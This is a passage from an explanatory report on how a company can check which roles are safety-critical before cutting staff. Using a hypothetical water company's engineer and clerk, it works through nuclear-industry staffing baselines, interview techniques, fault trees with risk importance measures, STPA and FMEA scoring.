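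The fifth step is to choose the posts and roles for the baseline. A post or role belongs there if its holder's action or inaction could affect nuclear safety, whether directly or indirectly, at once or much later. A control room operator's mistake may matter within seconds, while a designer's or quality inspector's may go undiscovered for years.

Taken literally, this rule would include almost everyone. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum gives the example of a canteen, which feeds people who do safety work. It advises leaving out such tenuous connections because fully scrutinizing every post would divert effort from the important ones. But ONR expects the baseline to extend down the organization, past senior management, until no effect on nuclear safety is apparent, and it specifically mentions control room staff and maintenance workers.

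To decide which roles are critical, some companies consider how directly a role affects safety, some how serious the effect could be, and some how much training the role requires. Judging by training would work badly for the water company. Repairing dosing equipment takes much longer to learn than issuing an order number, but when the engineer is away, nobody can make the repair until someone else issues the number.

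In the sixth step the company decides how many people it needs in each role and what skills they must have. This staffing is meant to provide a "fully capable organisation", one that can sustain safety in normal operation and in any events it can reasonably foresee. ONR also expects the baseline to cover periods of change. This is a much higher standard than minimum staffing, which may mean only enough people to shut the plant down, respond to an emergency or keep the plant safe once it has stopped. According to the forum, a site cannot operate at the minimum for long and should do so only in adverse circumstances. An optimizer given the minimum as its target will classify everybody above that number as spare.

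The calculation also has to include a "utilisation factor", the proportion of time a person is available after leave, sickness, training and other duties. If a role has enough work for four people, and each is available 80% of the time, the company needs 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 people. Software that compares the workload with the headcount would count the fifth person as surplus. If only one person holds a role and is available 80% of the time, nobody is available to do it one day in five, however light the work is.

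ONR expects the company to carry out a formal risk assessment for any absence longer than four weeks. Abolishing a post and leaving its duties uncovered creates a permanent absence, so it should need at least as much thought.

### What a contractor can replace

The forum puts outside suppliers into three categories. Contractors who work as part of the organization and fill a continuing safety role belong on the baseline alongside employees. The baseline excludes companies hired for a specific job, such as crane maintenance, as well as the emergency services and other bodies that the site does not control.

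The water company's repair contractor comes only for specific jobs, so it would be off the baseline. The company then needs what the industry calls an "intelligent customer", someone on staff who can specify the work and judge whether the contractor has done it properly. Here that is the engineer. If the company cuts the engineer and relies on the contractor, it may still get its repair, but nobody on staff will be able to tell whether the repair is any good.

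HSE gives similar advice, and adds that a company should have a contingency plan in case a contractor becomes unable or unwilling to do the work. It also tells companies to record what the employees being replaced by the contractor know. Those employees may know things the contractor's technicians can't learn from the manual, such as which valve sticks in cold weather.

### Finding the weak points

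The seventh step is to compare the people actually in post with the baseline and look for vulnerabilities. Some are visible in ordinary staff records, such as vacancies, long illnesses, and a group of employees who will all reach retirement age together. Others require a judgement about the work itself:

- **Singletons:** only one person has a capability.
- **Scarce skills:** replacements take years to train or are hard to recruit.
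- **Contractors:** the company depends too heavily on outsiders, or has too few people able to supervise them.
- **Overload:** one person holds more roles than they can manage, as the area manager at Hickson & Welch probably did.
- **Unwritten knowledge:** somebody knows how a particular site or machine behaves, and the knowledge will go when they do.

Many of these weaknesses are specific to one post, but company policy can also create them. A recruitment ban can turn each retirement into a lasting vacancy. The forum says that a company may decide to train more people in scarce skills than its workload requires, even though a cost model would count the extra people as spare.

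The forum limits the term "singleton" to technical competence, so an assessor at the water company would flag the engineer but might well miss the clerk. The clerk's knowledge could still be recorded as unwritten local knowledge, but only if somebody thought to ask about it.

In the eighth step, the company plans how to reduce each vulnerability. It can mark each post red, amber or green. Red means there is no plan and the company must act immediately, amber means a plan is under way, and green means the matter is under control. In the forum's example, an engineer's post is red because the engineer is a singleton with no immediate successor and no plan. A technician's post is amber because the technician has gaps in competence but has a development plan. A principal engineer's post is green because the successor has finished training.

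These colours describe the state of the plan, not how much harm the loss would do, so two red posts may differ enormously in importance. An optimizer also should not treat green as permission to cut. The principal engineer and the trained successor can cover for each other, like Ann and Bill, so a restructuring must not remove both. However, a baseline can legitimately help a company find posts that it can spare. In the forum's example, the baseline requires one person in a policy role and the company has four, though some of them may do useful work unrelated to safety.

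### What the indicators can detect

ONR puts more weight on performance indicators than on detailed task analysis when a company justifies its staffing, because analysing every task would be impracticable. The forum divides these indicators into leading ones, which can warn of a failure before it happens, and lagging ones, which record trouble that has already occurred. Its leading indicators include the number of vacancies, singletons, people with several roles, and staff with less than a year or two in their jobs. Its lagging indicators include overtime, late work, safety incidents and the number of times staffing fell to the minimum. HSE recommends starting to measure before a reorganization, so that there are earlier figures to compare the later ones with.

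Most of these indicators detect overwork better than they detect dependence on someone who is rarely needed. If the water company cut its engineer, overtime and backlogs might not increase until the next dosing fault, which could be years away. The count of singletons is more useful because it can reveal the dependence before anything goes wrong, but it is only as accurate as the company's knowledge of who can do what.

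For the same reason, a good safety record is weak evidence that staffing is adequate. The forum accepts past workload, overtime and maintenance backlogs at a given staffing level as possible justification for keeping that level. This is reasonable for daily work, but not for a fault that occurs once in two years.

The ninth and last step is to keep the baseline up to date and use it in planning. The forum recommends a review at least once a year, and some companies review each department every quarter. If the same vulnerability is still open after several reviews, the department may be neglecting it, or the baseline may be wrong and the company may not need the role.

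A baseline is much more complete than a map of one reorganization, and software can easily count its vacant roles or flag a plan that removes a listed role. Its weakness is the effort people need to keep it accurate. A company that makes no nuclear material could reasonably limit its baseline to the few functions whose failure would cause intolerable harm.

### Questions that uncover informal work

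All three methods require finding out what people actually do. Job descriptions are a start, but HSE says that staff at all levels, possibly including contractors and agency workers, have unique knowledge of how their work is really done.

Interviewers should ask people what happened in the last emergency. Asking "Is your job critical?" is almost useless, because nobody is neutral about their own job. The interviewer should find out who noticed the problem and how, whom they called first, and what they did if that person didn't answer. It also matters who had the key, the password or the authority to spend money. The interviewer should follow the story until the function was working again, because the least visible steps often come near the end.

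At the water company, an operator might remember a dosing fault on a Sunday three years ago. When the alarm sounded, the operator called the engineer, who was on holiday, and then the repair contractor, which refused to send anyone without an order number. Eventually the operator found the clerk's home number, and the clerk issued the order. This one story reveals both roles the optimizer missed. The interviewer can then look for the call in the phone records or the order in the accounts, which is much easier with a date.

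Some important functions have not had a recent emergency, so the interviewer can also ask what people do that is not in their job description, what they do only once a year, and which tasks colleagues bring to them because nobody else knows how. Another useful question is who gets called when something breaks, and the interviewer should ask the callers as well as the person they call. The interviewer should also talk to the repair contractor, whose dispatcher may know the clerk by name but never have heard of the manager.

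Some experts cannot describe everything they know while sitting in an office. The engineer may remember the sticking valve only while standing beside it, so a demonstration at the equipment can reveal more than another hour of questions. The nuclear forum notes that some companies record structured interviews with long-serving employees before they leave, but that a short notice period may not allow enough time. Interviews that begin after the redundancy letters go out are likely to be too late, and the people who received the letters may be less willing to help.

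### When the answer could cost someone their job

Employees who know that cuts are coming have a reason to exaggerate their importance and hoard knowledge. If an engineer writes a clear repair procedure and teaches it to an operator, the company becomes safer, but the engineer becomes easier to dismiss. An optimizer that cuts people once others can cover for them would therefore discourage employees from training each other.

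An employee may also stay silent because the workaround that keeps a process going breaks a company rule. Others do not think of their informal work as work. The clerk might describe only the invoices and forget a phone call made on a Sunday three years ago.

The company can reduce these incentives by making the list before it looks for cuts and by explaining that the list protects functions, not the people who now perform them. It can also reward people for training a backup, or promise that nobody will lose a post because they documented it. Such a promise gives up some possible savings, and employees will believe it only if the company has kept its promises before.

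Specific questions also help, because an emergency with a date, a contractor's invoice and two witnesses is harder to invent than a general claim to be indispensable. Interviewers should take particular note when one employee describes another's work as essential, although friends may protect each other. They should also check any claim that nobody else could do a job, since a colleague may have done it last year.

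The people planning the cuts have incentives too. HSE acknowledges that the "emotions and agendas" of a reorganization can make it hard to consider employees' knowledge properly, but it also warns decision-makers about their own lack of objectivity. They may be enthusiastic about the plan, under pressure from a parent company or a tight budget, or overworked. A manager who has already promised the savings has a reason to dismiss every objection as self-interested.

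HSE recommends having independent experts, from inside or outside the company, review the plans and assessments. The nuclear forum likewise wants qualified people to independently validate the scope of the work, role definitions and staffing figures. The reviewer needs to understand the work and have nothing to gain from the result. For example, an accountant from head office might have no stake in the engineer's job but be unable to judge the repair, while an engineer from a neighbouring water company could judge it in an afternoon.

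A reviewer should check what the list leaves out as well as what it claims, for instance by picking a few unlisted jobs and asking what would stop without them. At the water company, the reviewer might conclude that the engineer had overstated how hard the repair is, since the contractor's technicians can do it too. The reviewer would also find that the clerk, who had claimed nothing, is the only person who can get those technicians to come.

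## Tracing failures back to roles with a fault tree

The water company learned from the operator's story about a Sunday dosing fault that a repair can depend on its engineer and its clerk. To work out how much more danger its customers would face if it cut one or both of them, the company can use a *fault tree*, a diagram that breaks one unwanted event down into the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. Safety engineers mostly draw fault trees for machinery, but the diagram can include a person's absence as easily as a broken pump.

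*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had been running a course on it since 1975. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) calls the 1981 handbook the leading technical source on the subject.

### Building the tree

The analyst first chooses the *top event*, the unwanted event at the head of the tree. Vesely and colleagues warn that the analysis becomes unmanageable if this event is too general, and gives too narrow a view of the system if it is too specific. For the water company, "something goes wrong with the water" would be too general, and "the engineer misses a call on a Sunday" too specific. A suitable top event is "a dosing fault harms customers because nobody detects and repairs it within 24 hours".

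Next, the analyst asks what would directly bring about the top event, asks the same question about each answer, and stops at events whose probability somebody can estimate. A "gate" connects each event to the ones below it. Under an OR gate, any one of the lower events is enough to cause the upper one. Under an AND gate, all of them must occur. The water company's tree has one OR gate and two AND gates:

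- Harm to customers, if either of these occurs (OR):
  - Detection fails, if both of these occur (AND):
    - The alarm fails: probability 0.1
    - The laboratory misses the fault: 0.1
  - Repair fails, if both of these occur (AND):
    - The engineer is unavailable: 0.2
    - The clerk's call-out of the contractor fails: 0.05

In a fault tree about staffing, each AND gate represents a backup, so confusing AND and OR gates is a serious mistake. Vesely and colleagues suggest checking that the events under an OR gate are more specific versions of the event above, not causes of it. For example, "the clerk is away" doesn't belong under "repair fails" with an OR gate, because the clerk's absence does no harm while the engineer is there to do the repair. If a cause seems to act through an OR gate, the analyst has probably missed an AND gate.

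A tree includes only the faults that the analyst considers most credible. This one leaves out the operators, who have to respond to the alarm, and the manager. Nobody has proposed cutting them, so the company can assume for now that they will do their jobs. If it later considers cutting an operator, it will have to add the operators to the tree first, because otherwise the calculation will give them no importance.

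### Minimal cut sets

A *minimal cut set* is a combination of failures that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be if any one of them were removed. The water company's tree has two. In one, the alarm and the laboratory both fail. In the other, the engineer is unavailable and the clerk's call-out fails. No single failure causes harm. Some designers formally require this of a system, and they can check it by looking for cut sets with only one member.

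To see what a staff cut would do, the analyst deletes the role from every cut set that contains it. If the company eliminates the clerk's role, the second set shrinks to the engineer alone, so nobody can do the repair when the engineer is away. If it eliminates the engineer's role too, the set is empty, so every dosing fault harms customers even if nothing else goes wrong. The company can reach this conclusion without estimating any probabilities.

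In a large organization the analysis needs software. Vesely and colleagues mention a tree with 299 basic events that had more than 64 million cut sets. To save time, analysts often discard the larger sets, since several independent failures seldom coincide. That is usually sensible for machinery but could be dangerous in a restructuring. Suppose four people can cover for each other and each is away one day in ten. All four are away only one day in 10,000, so the software might well discard that set. But if the plan cuts three of them, nobody is there one day in ten. The software should therefore remove the posts that the plan cuts before it discards large sets.

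### Calculating the risk

If the events under an AND gate are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Detection fails with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and repair fails with probability 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. For an OR gate, the analyst calculates the chance that neither event occurs and subtracts it from one:

1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.01) = 0.0199

Adding the two probabilities gives 0.02. This double-counts the case in which both fail, but the approximation is close enough when the probabilities are small. Dosing faults occur once every two years on average, so a 0.0199 chance of harm per fault means that harm occurs about once a century.

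Haugen and Rausand's *Importance of Basic Events* defines three relevant measures of how much one event in the tree matters. Let Q be the current probability of the top event, Q₁ its probability if the event in question is certain to occur, and Q₀ its probability if that event cannot occur.

- *Risk achievement worth* = Q₁ / Q. This is how many times likelier the top event becomes when one element is certain to be missing.
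- *Birnbaum importance* = Q₁ − Q₀. This is the difference between certain failure and perfect reliability.
- *Fussell-Vesely importance* = the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the event has occurred, given that the top event has occurred. This is roughly the event's share of the present risk.

| Event | Risk achievement worth | Birnbaum importance | Fussell-Vesely importance |
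|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm fails | 5.5 | 0.099 | 50% |
| The laboratory misses the fault | 5.5 | 0.099 | 50% |
| The engineer is unavailable | 3.0 | 0.050 | 50% |
| The clerk's call-out fails | 10.5 | 0.198 | 50% |

Fussell-Vesely importance is the same for all four events, because each belongs to one of two equally likely cut sets. It can help the company decide which failures to make rarer, but it is a poor guide to which roles to cut, because an employee who almost never fails contributes little to the present risk and so may look dispensable.

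Birnbaum importance ranks the events sensibly here, but it compares losing the clerk with having a perfect clerk, rather than the imperfect one the company has. It therefore overstates the effect of abolishing the post. The error is small in this case, but it would be large for a post that is already vacant nine days in ten, where abolition would change very little.

Risk achievement worth is suited to evaluating a proposed removal because it compares the organization without the role to the organization as it is now. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) introduced it to identify the features that most need to stay reliable. *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application* (Vesely and Davis, 1985) explicitly applied such measures to human actions as well as equipment.

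Risk achievement worth is still only a ratio, and ten times a negligible risk may be negligible, so the company should look at Q₁ as well. There is also no natural threshold. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the NRC's chairman, notes that nuclear applications use different numbers to class a component as highly significant. Some require a risk achievement worth above 2 and a Fussell-Vesely importance above 0.005, and all four of the water company's events would meet both criteria.

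### Removing people instead of events

In the table, losing the engineer seems to matter least, with a risk achievement worth of only 3.0. But that figure covers only the engineer's part in repairs. The engineer also maintains the alarm, and an alarm that nobody maintains will sooner or later stop working. To model the removal of the person, the company has to treat both events as certain. Detection then fails whenever the laboratory misses the fault, and repair fails whenever the call-out does:

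1 − (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.05) = 0.145

That is 7.3 times the present risk. If somebody else could keep the alarm working, the risk would go back to 3.0 times the present level, so it is worth checking whether anyone could.

| Who is cut | Chance of harm per dosing fault | Compared with now | Average time between harmful faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.0199 | 1 | 101 years |
| Analyst | 0.109 | 5.5 times | 18 years |
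| Engineer | 0.145 | 7.3 times | 14 years |
| Clerk | 0.208 | 10.5 times | 10 years |
| Clerk and engineer | 1 | 50 times | 2 years |

The clerk comes out on top because the engineer, the only alternative, is away a fifth of the time.

The optimizer proposed cutting both. Scored separately, losing the clerk adds 0.188 to the chance of harm and losing the engineer adds 0.125. Adding these to the present 0.0199 gives 0.333, or about 17 times the present risk. The true chance of harm with both gone is 1, three times as high. The separate scores understate the risk because each assumes that the other person is still there. Multiplying the present risk by the risk ratio for each cut also fails, because it gives about 1.5, which is too high to be a probability.

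The company can't fix this with a safety margin, because the error depends on who covers for whom. For the clerk and the analyst, who belong to different cut sets, adding the effects gives 0.297, slightly more than the true 0.28. For the engineer and the analyst, it gives 0.234, but the true figure is again 1, because the alarm no longer works and nobody tests the water. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards pointed out that a group of components can be significant even if no single member is. The only safe procedure is to put the whole plan into the tree and recalculate, which software can do for every combination of cuts.

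Experience might not correct the mistake for a while, since a whole year can easily pass without a dosing fault.

### When failures are not independent

Multiplying probabilities under an AND gate is correct only if one event does not make the other more likely. The chance of both is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Suppose the clerk and the engineer take their holidays in the same weeks, so that the clerk's call-out fails only on days when the engineer is away. Their individual probabilities are still 0.05 and 0.2, but the chance that both fail is now 0.05 instead of 0.01. The chance of harm triples to about 0.06, even though the company has not cut any staff.

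Failures in different branches are also linked when they depend on the same person. If the engineer is ill for six months, the company loses its repairer and the alarm begins to deteriorate, so failures on both sides of the tree become more likely at the same time. The analyst can account for this by adding a single event, "the engineer's post is vacant", to both branches. The tree then has two more cut sets, one combining the vacancy with a missed laboratory test and the other combining it with a failed call-out.

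Other common causes are harder to spot. Vesely and colleagues recommend labelling each component with attributes such as its manufacturer, location and maintenance, then searching for cut sets whose members all share a label. An organization could label its people by office, employer, holiday calendar and eligibility for a severance offer. If everyone in a cut set can take the same offer, the organization may lose them all, including the backups, on the same day.

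### Where the numbers come from

The engineer's is probably the easiest of the tree's four probabilities to estimate, because the company can use records of leave, sickness and training. The company can test the alarm, but even ten tests would leave a wide range. One failure in ten gives an estimate of 0.1, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.003 to 0.45. The company could test the laboratory with deliberately underdosed samples. The figure of 0.05 for the clerk's call-out is little better than a guess, because the company has only one remembered success, on a Sunday, to base it on.

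Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, lists other sources for such cases, including data from similar systems elsewhere and expert opinion. She advises consulting several experts, and only on matters they have real experience with, because experts can be biased and some are unaware of the gaps in their knowledge.

Analysts also use human reliability analysis, a family of methods that estimate how likely somebody is to make a mistake from conditions such as fatigue, training and teamwork. The results can vary greatly with the evidence used. In *Data-theoretic methodology and computational platform to quantify organizational factors*, Pence, Sakurahara and colleagues estimated in two ways the probability that training at a nuclear plant is poor. They got 0.0296 from regulations, industry documents and research, after converting verbal judgements into numbers, with "likely" counting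 as 0.78. They got 0.00023 by searching about 15,000 entries in one plant's log of problems for relevant keywords. The first estimate is almost 130 times the second. They combined the two into a distribution with a median of 0.0039, but acknowledged that a year of records from one plant was a limited sample.

Equipment data is uncertain too. The *Fault Tree Handbook* puts the chance that an emergency diesel generator fails to start at 3%, with a range of 1% to 10%. It states that "extreme precision is not required (and is not believed!)" and advises analysts to aim for the right order of magnitude.

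Rerunning the calculation with different inputs shows which conclusions are reliable. If the true values of all four probabilities are double the estimates, the present chance of harm is 0.078, and if they are half, it is 0.005. So the company should not rely heavily on the "once a century" figure. If only the clerk's figure is wrong, and the call-out fails 20% of the time instead of 5%, the present risk rises to 0.0496. Cutting the clerk still gives 0.208, but that is only 4.2 times the present risk. Cutting the engineer gives 0.28, or 5.6 times the present risk, so the engineer becomes the more important of the two.

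Cutting the clerk gives the same 0.208 in both cases because the clerk's reliability no longer matters. To judge a removal, the company mainly needs good estimates for the people who would remain. None of these changes affects the joint cut, because without the clerk and the engineer the chance of harm is 1 whatever the other numbers are.

Large uncertainties don't justify skipping the calculation. According to NASA, an early estimate of a mission's chance of success was so low that the agency abandoned quantitative risk analysis and relied on qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

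### Adding managers and trainers

Some roles affect safety without appearing in any accident sequence. A trainer influences how well an operator reads an alarm, and whoever sets the budget influences how often the alarm is tested. Conventional fault trees usually leave these roles out, and several researchers have tried to include them.

*The SAM Framework* (Murphy and Paté-Cornell, 1996) starts with a risk model of the physical system, then adds the actions of the people who affect it, and finally the management decisions that affect those people (SAM stands for system, action, management). The National Academies' *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis* applies SAM to a ship that loses power and runs aground. The power failure depends partly on maintenance, which depends on time and money. Whether the crew can control the drifting ship depends on their skill, which depends on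 hiring and training. The same text criticizes the popular assumption that human error causes 80% of accidents, on the grounds that almost any failure can be traced to a human decision if the analyst goes back far enough.

Paté-Cornell used this approach to study anesthesia, where about one operation in 10,000 led to death or brain damage. Hospitals worried most about anesthetists who abused drugs or alcohol, but in the model, ordinary distraction and incompetence accounted for more of the risk. The model predicted that regular recertification would reduce the risk by 23 to 29%, simulator training by 16%, better supervision of trainees by 14%, and shorter hours by 6%. These figures rely heavily on expert opinion. They also estimate only the effects of improvements, so a hospital could not conclude that abolishing supervision would increase the risk by only 14%.

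The effects of cutting a trainer may take years to develop, which a fault tree cannot easily show. Mohaghegh, Kazemi and Mosleh (2009), in *Incorporating organizational factors into Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) of complex socio-technical systems*, combined fault trees with three other techniques: system dynamics, which simulates gradual changes and feedback; Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one condition depends on others; and event sequence diagrams, which trace the order in which events can lead to an accident. They applied the combination to airline maintenance. This shows that analysts can build such a model, but they would need records from real reorganizations to establish whether it can predict what happens when a company cuts its trainers. A model this elaborate would cost the water company more than it is worth. The company could simply note that the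 engineer trains the operators and ask who would do it instead.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, and others raise a more basic objection. They argue that many accidents arise from interactions among parts that all work as intended, so a method for finding failures will miss these accidents. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a case in which software worked as designed but an unplanned interaction caused the trouble. It illustrates the mechanism with a spacecraft whose computer turns off a thruster in flight because its data wrongly indicates that the craft has landed.

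The same thing can happen among people. Suppose the water company's laboratory finds low chlorine and the clerk calls the contractor. Meanwhile, an operator raises the dose by hand, as the procedure requires. The next sample is normal, so the manager cancels the visit to save money. At the end of the shift the operator switches the dosing back to automatic, and underdosed water flows again. Everyone has done their job, and the fault tree shows both the detection and the call-out as successful.

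Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) has a chapter on organizations, and *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out the method's four steps. The analyst defines the losses to prevent, diagrams who or what controls what and with what feedback, identifies control actions that could be unsafe, and works out how each could happen.

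*Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways an action can be unsafe. Somebody may fail to take it when safety requires it, take it when it is dangerous, take it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. For the contractor's visit, the analyst would ask what happens if the manager ends it too soon, and what the manager knows when deciding. The analyst would find that nobody tells the manager when an operator is controlling the dose by hand. If the engineer normally passes this on after reading the operators' log, the company has found another dependency on the engineer that was not in its tree.

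Defenders of fault trees can reply that a tree may include such events. Vesely and colleagues distinguish a failure from a fault, which is any event that is wrong in its context. In their example, an American Civil War general sent an officer three successive messages. All three messengers arrived, but in the wrong order. No messenger failed, but the mix-up was a fault, so it can go into a tree. This answers the objection in principle, but the analyst still has to think of the event, and STPA's questions seem more likely to prompt the analyst to do so.

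STPA, by contrast, does not produce probabilities by itself. It could show that the company depends on both the clerk and the engineer, but not that losing the clerk makes harm ten times more likely. Paté-Cornell argues that qualitative methods in general do not let people compare risks rationally. Pence and colleagues note that Leveson's simulations of organizations lack a detailed model of the technical system.

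The water company can use STPA to look for ways harm could occur and add them to the tree. Suppose it finds one that doesn't involve the clerk and has a 1% chance of causing harm in any dosing fault. The clerk's risk achievement worth falls from 10.5 to 7.3, but only because the present risk is higher than the company thought. The chance of harm without the clerk rises only from 0.208 to 0.216.

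## Scoring the loss of each role

A fault tree starts from one unwanted event and works back to the roles that prevent it. A company with several hundred roles could hardly draw a tree for every event that might matter, so it may prefer to ask what losing each role would do. Engineers do this for machinery with *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), a table that lists how each part can fail, what the effect would be, and how urgently to act. The method dates from a 1949 US military standard, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, according to *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022).

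### From machine parts to roles

Each row of an FMEA describes one way a part can fail. A row for a headlight switch might list its function as turning the lights on and off, and its failure mode as sticking in the "on" position in cold weather. Other columns give the effect (perhaps a flat battery), the cause, and whatever the maker already does to prevent or catch the failure.

The team then gives the row three scores from 1 to 10. Severity runs from an effect nobody notices to one that could endanger somebody without warning. Occurrence is how often the cause arises. A higher detection score means the failure is harder to catch.

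To adapt the table to staff, a company gives each role, rather than each post, its own row. The table should list ways a role can be weakened as well as lost. Esso's engineers kept their jobs when they moved to Melbourne, but they could no longer walk over to an operator at Longford. The table also needs one column for how long it would take to find a replacement and another for how long the harm would take to arrive. If finding a replacement would take longer, the company has to arrange one before the cut.

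Here are two rows for the water company, which is considering whether to cut its clerk or one of its two operators:

| Column | Clerk | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Issues the order number for emergency repairs | Adjusts the pumps as demand changes |
| How the role is lost | The company cuts the post | The company cuts one of two posts |
| Effect | If the engineer is away during a dosing fault, nobody repairs it | Water pressure drops and customers complain |
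| Existing cover | None | The other operator, who falls behind |
| Time until harm shows | Possibly years | Days |
| Time to replace | Minutes, if the clerk is still there to teach it | Months |
| Severity | 9 | 6 |
| Occurrence | 2 | 9 |
| Detection | 9 | 3 |

The operators' response to the low-chlorine alarm would need a separate row.

The occurrence score should rate how often the company needs the role. Dosing faults occur once every two years and the engineer is away a fifth of the time, so the company needs an emergency order number about once in ten years, while it needs somebody to adjust the pumps every day. An ordinary FMEA would instead rate how often the clerk is absent, which is reasonable for illness or resignation, but a cut makes the absence certain. If the team took that into account, every role on the list of cuts would score 10, and the column would be useless for comparing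 them. If it ignored the cut, a clerk who never missed a day would look like the safest person to dismiss.

That calculation assumes that the engineer stays. If the plan cuts the engineer too, every dosing fault requires an order number, so the need arises five times as often. Barsalou notes that FMEA does not deal with failures caused by several events together, and Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025), in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, found in their review that it often misses unexpected interactions between components. The team can reduce the problem by filling in the table as if the company had already made all the plan's other cuts. For the roles that turn out to matter, the team should still analyze the whole plan with a fault tree.

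### Two roles with the same score

The traditional way to rank the rows is by *risk priority number*, which is severity × occurrence × detection. The team starts with the highest number and works down until it runs out of time or money. For the water company the results are:

- Clerk: 9 × 2 × 9 = 162
- Operator: 6 × 9 × 3 = 162

So a cut that could eventually let unsafe water reach customers ranks the same as one that would cause low pressure and many phone calls.

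The scores are ranks, so they put things in order without measuring how far apart they are. The company needs the pumps adjusted about 3,650 times for every time it needs an emergency order number, yet the occurrence scores of 9 and 2 reduce this to a ratio of 4.5. Unsafe water, at 9, counts as only one and a half times as bad as low pressure, at 6. The product of the scores is therefore not an expected loss, which the team would get by multiplying real frequencies by real losses.

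Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, raise further objections, drawing on earlier work by Bowles. Multiplying the scores can produce only 120 different numbers between 1 and 1,000. The two highest are 1,000 and 900, so a one-point difference on one scale can change the result by 100 at the top of the range. Some results, including 120, can come from 24 different combinations of scores.

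A one-point disagreement can also change the total a lot. Raising the clerk's occurrence score from 2 to 3 increases the total from 162 to 243, and lowering it to 1 reduces the total to 81. Raising the operator's occurrence score from 9 to 10 adds only 18. The clerk's ranking therefore depends heavily on one point in the estimate of how often a rare event happens, which is the estimate the company is least able to check.

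### The car industry's replacement

In 2019 the American and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that replaces the multiplication with a lookup table called Action Priority. The table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection, and rates each row High, Medium or Low. For a High row, the team must either improve the precautions or record why the present ones are good enough. For a Medium row it should do one or the other, and for a Low row it need not do either.

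The version of the table in Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a software company's help page, rates the clerk High and the operator Medium, which is a clear improvement. Using it does not necessarily mean more work. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of scores and found that acting on every High and Medium row would require about as many actions as acting on every risk priority number of 100 or more.

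The table rates any row with an occurrence score of 1 as Low, even if the severity is 10. That makes sense if 1 means that the failure practically cannot happen. But if the team also uses 1 for "hardly ever needed", the table will rate the loss of an emergency role as Low, however severe the consequences. A company that adapts the table should keep 1 for roles that it will never need again.

The clerk's High rating also depends on the detection score. With the same severity and occurrence, a detection score of 5 or 6 would lower the rating to Medium, and a score of 4 or less would lower it to Low. A manager who assumes someone would notice the problem could therefore give a low detection score and take the clerk off the list of concerns.

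*Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026) compared Action Priority with the older method of ranking failures, using 63 possible radiotherapy failures scored by nine physicists from cancer centres in Ontario. Action Priority rated 7 failures High or Medium. The older method, which takes the top quarter of risk priority numbers plus everything with a severity of at least 8, selected the same 7 and 23 more. Sixteen of those 23 had a severity of 8 or 9, including a treatment machine moving the wrong filter into place.

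Rangel and colleagues regard the shorter list as an advantage, and they found that it took less than half the time to produce. Many of the severe failures it left out were both rare and easy to catch. A hospital with several layers of checks may have good reason to leave them out. In a reorganization, though, the people who do the checking may themselves be cut, so a company should review every row with a severity of 9 or 10, regardless of the table's recommendation.

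The length of the list also depended on how the physicists combined their scores. For the list of 7, they used the lowest occurrence score anyone gave, the highest severity score and the average detection score. When they used the worst score for all three, Action Priority selected 38 of the 63.

### How far scorers agree

In 2009 two teams at English teaching hospitals separately analysed the use of the same two antibiotics. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. The teams' scores also differed markedly, so the hospitals would have set different priorities.

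Shebl and colleagues then compared the teams' work with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, nine were of kinds that neither team had listed, and seven of those nine were missed doses, the failure that staff reported most often. The sample is small, and staff do not report every incident. Still, it is worrying that two teams of professionals overlooked such an ordinary failure. A team at the water company could just as easily leave out the order number, in which case its loss would not be scored at all.

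Scorers from the same profession tend to agree more with each other. At a cancer centre in Singapore, three physicists and three radiation therapists scored parts of a new proton treatment. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, Koh, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured agreement with a coefficient that equals 1 for perfect agreement, and counted anything below 0.5 as low. For the step that checks whether the treatment suits a patient, the physicists' agreement on detection was 0.95. Adding the therapists' scores lowered this to 0.39, and lowered agreement on the risk priority number from 0.64 to 0.44. The physicists agreed well on severity throughout.

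The Ontario physicists also disagreed more about detection than about any other score, even after discussing it. This is unfortunate because the detection score can determine whether a rare but severe loss, such as that of the clerk, counts as High or Low.

Other hospital studies found equally wide differences between individuals. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a British centre, people's scores differed by more than five points on at least one scale for 17 of 34 failures. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, each participant's highest risk priority number fell somewhere between 90 and 420. With a fixed threshold of 125, which some radiotherapy departments use, one participant's scores would have led to no action and another's to quite a lot.

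All these studies come from hospitals, and none concerns staff cuts. Scorers would probably agree less if their own jobs and their friends' jobs were at stake.

The company can remove some of the disagreement. In Ontario, part of it came from vague descriptions, and the physicists' scores moved closer together once they had rewritten each failure as a concrete case. "The dosing fails on a Sunday, the engineer is on holiday and the contractor wants an order number" is much easier to score consistently than "loss of administrative support". The company can also ask for quantities before ranks, such as how many times a year somebody needs the role and how many hours would pass before its loss caused harm. When an operator gives the clerk's loss a 9 and the manager gives it a 2, the company should find out what the operator knows before averaging the scores.

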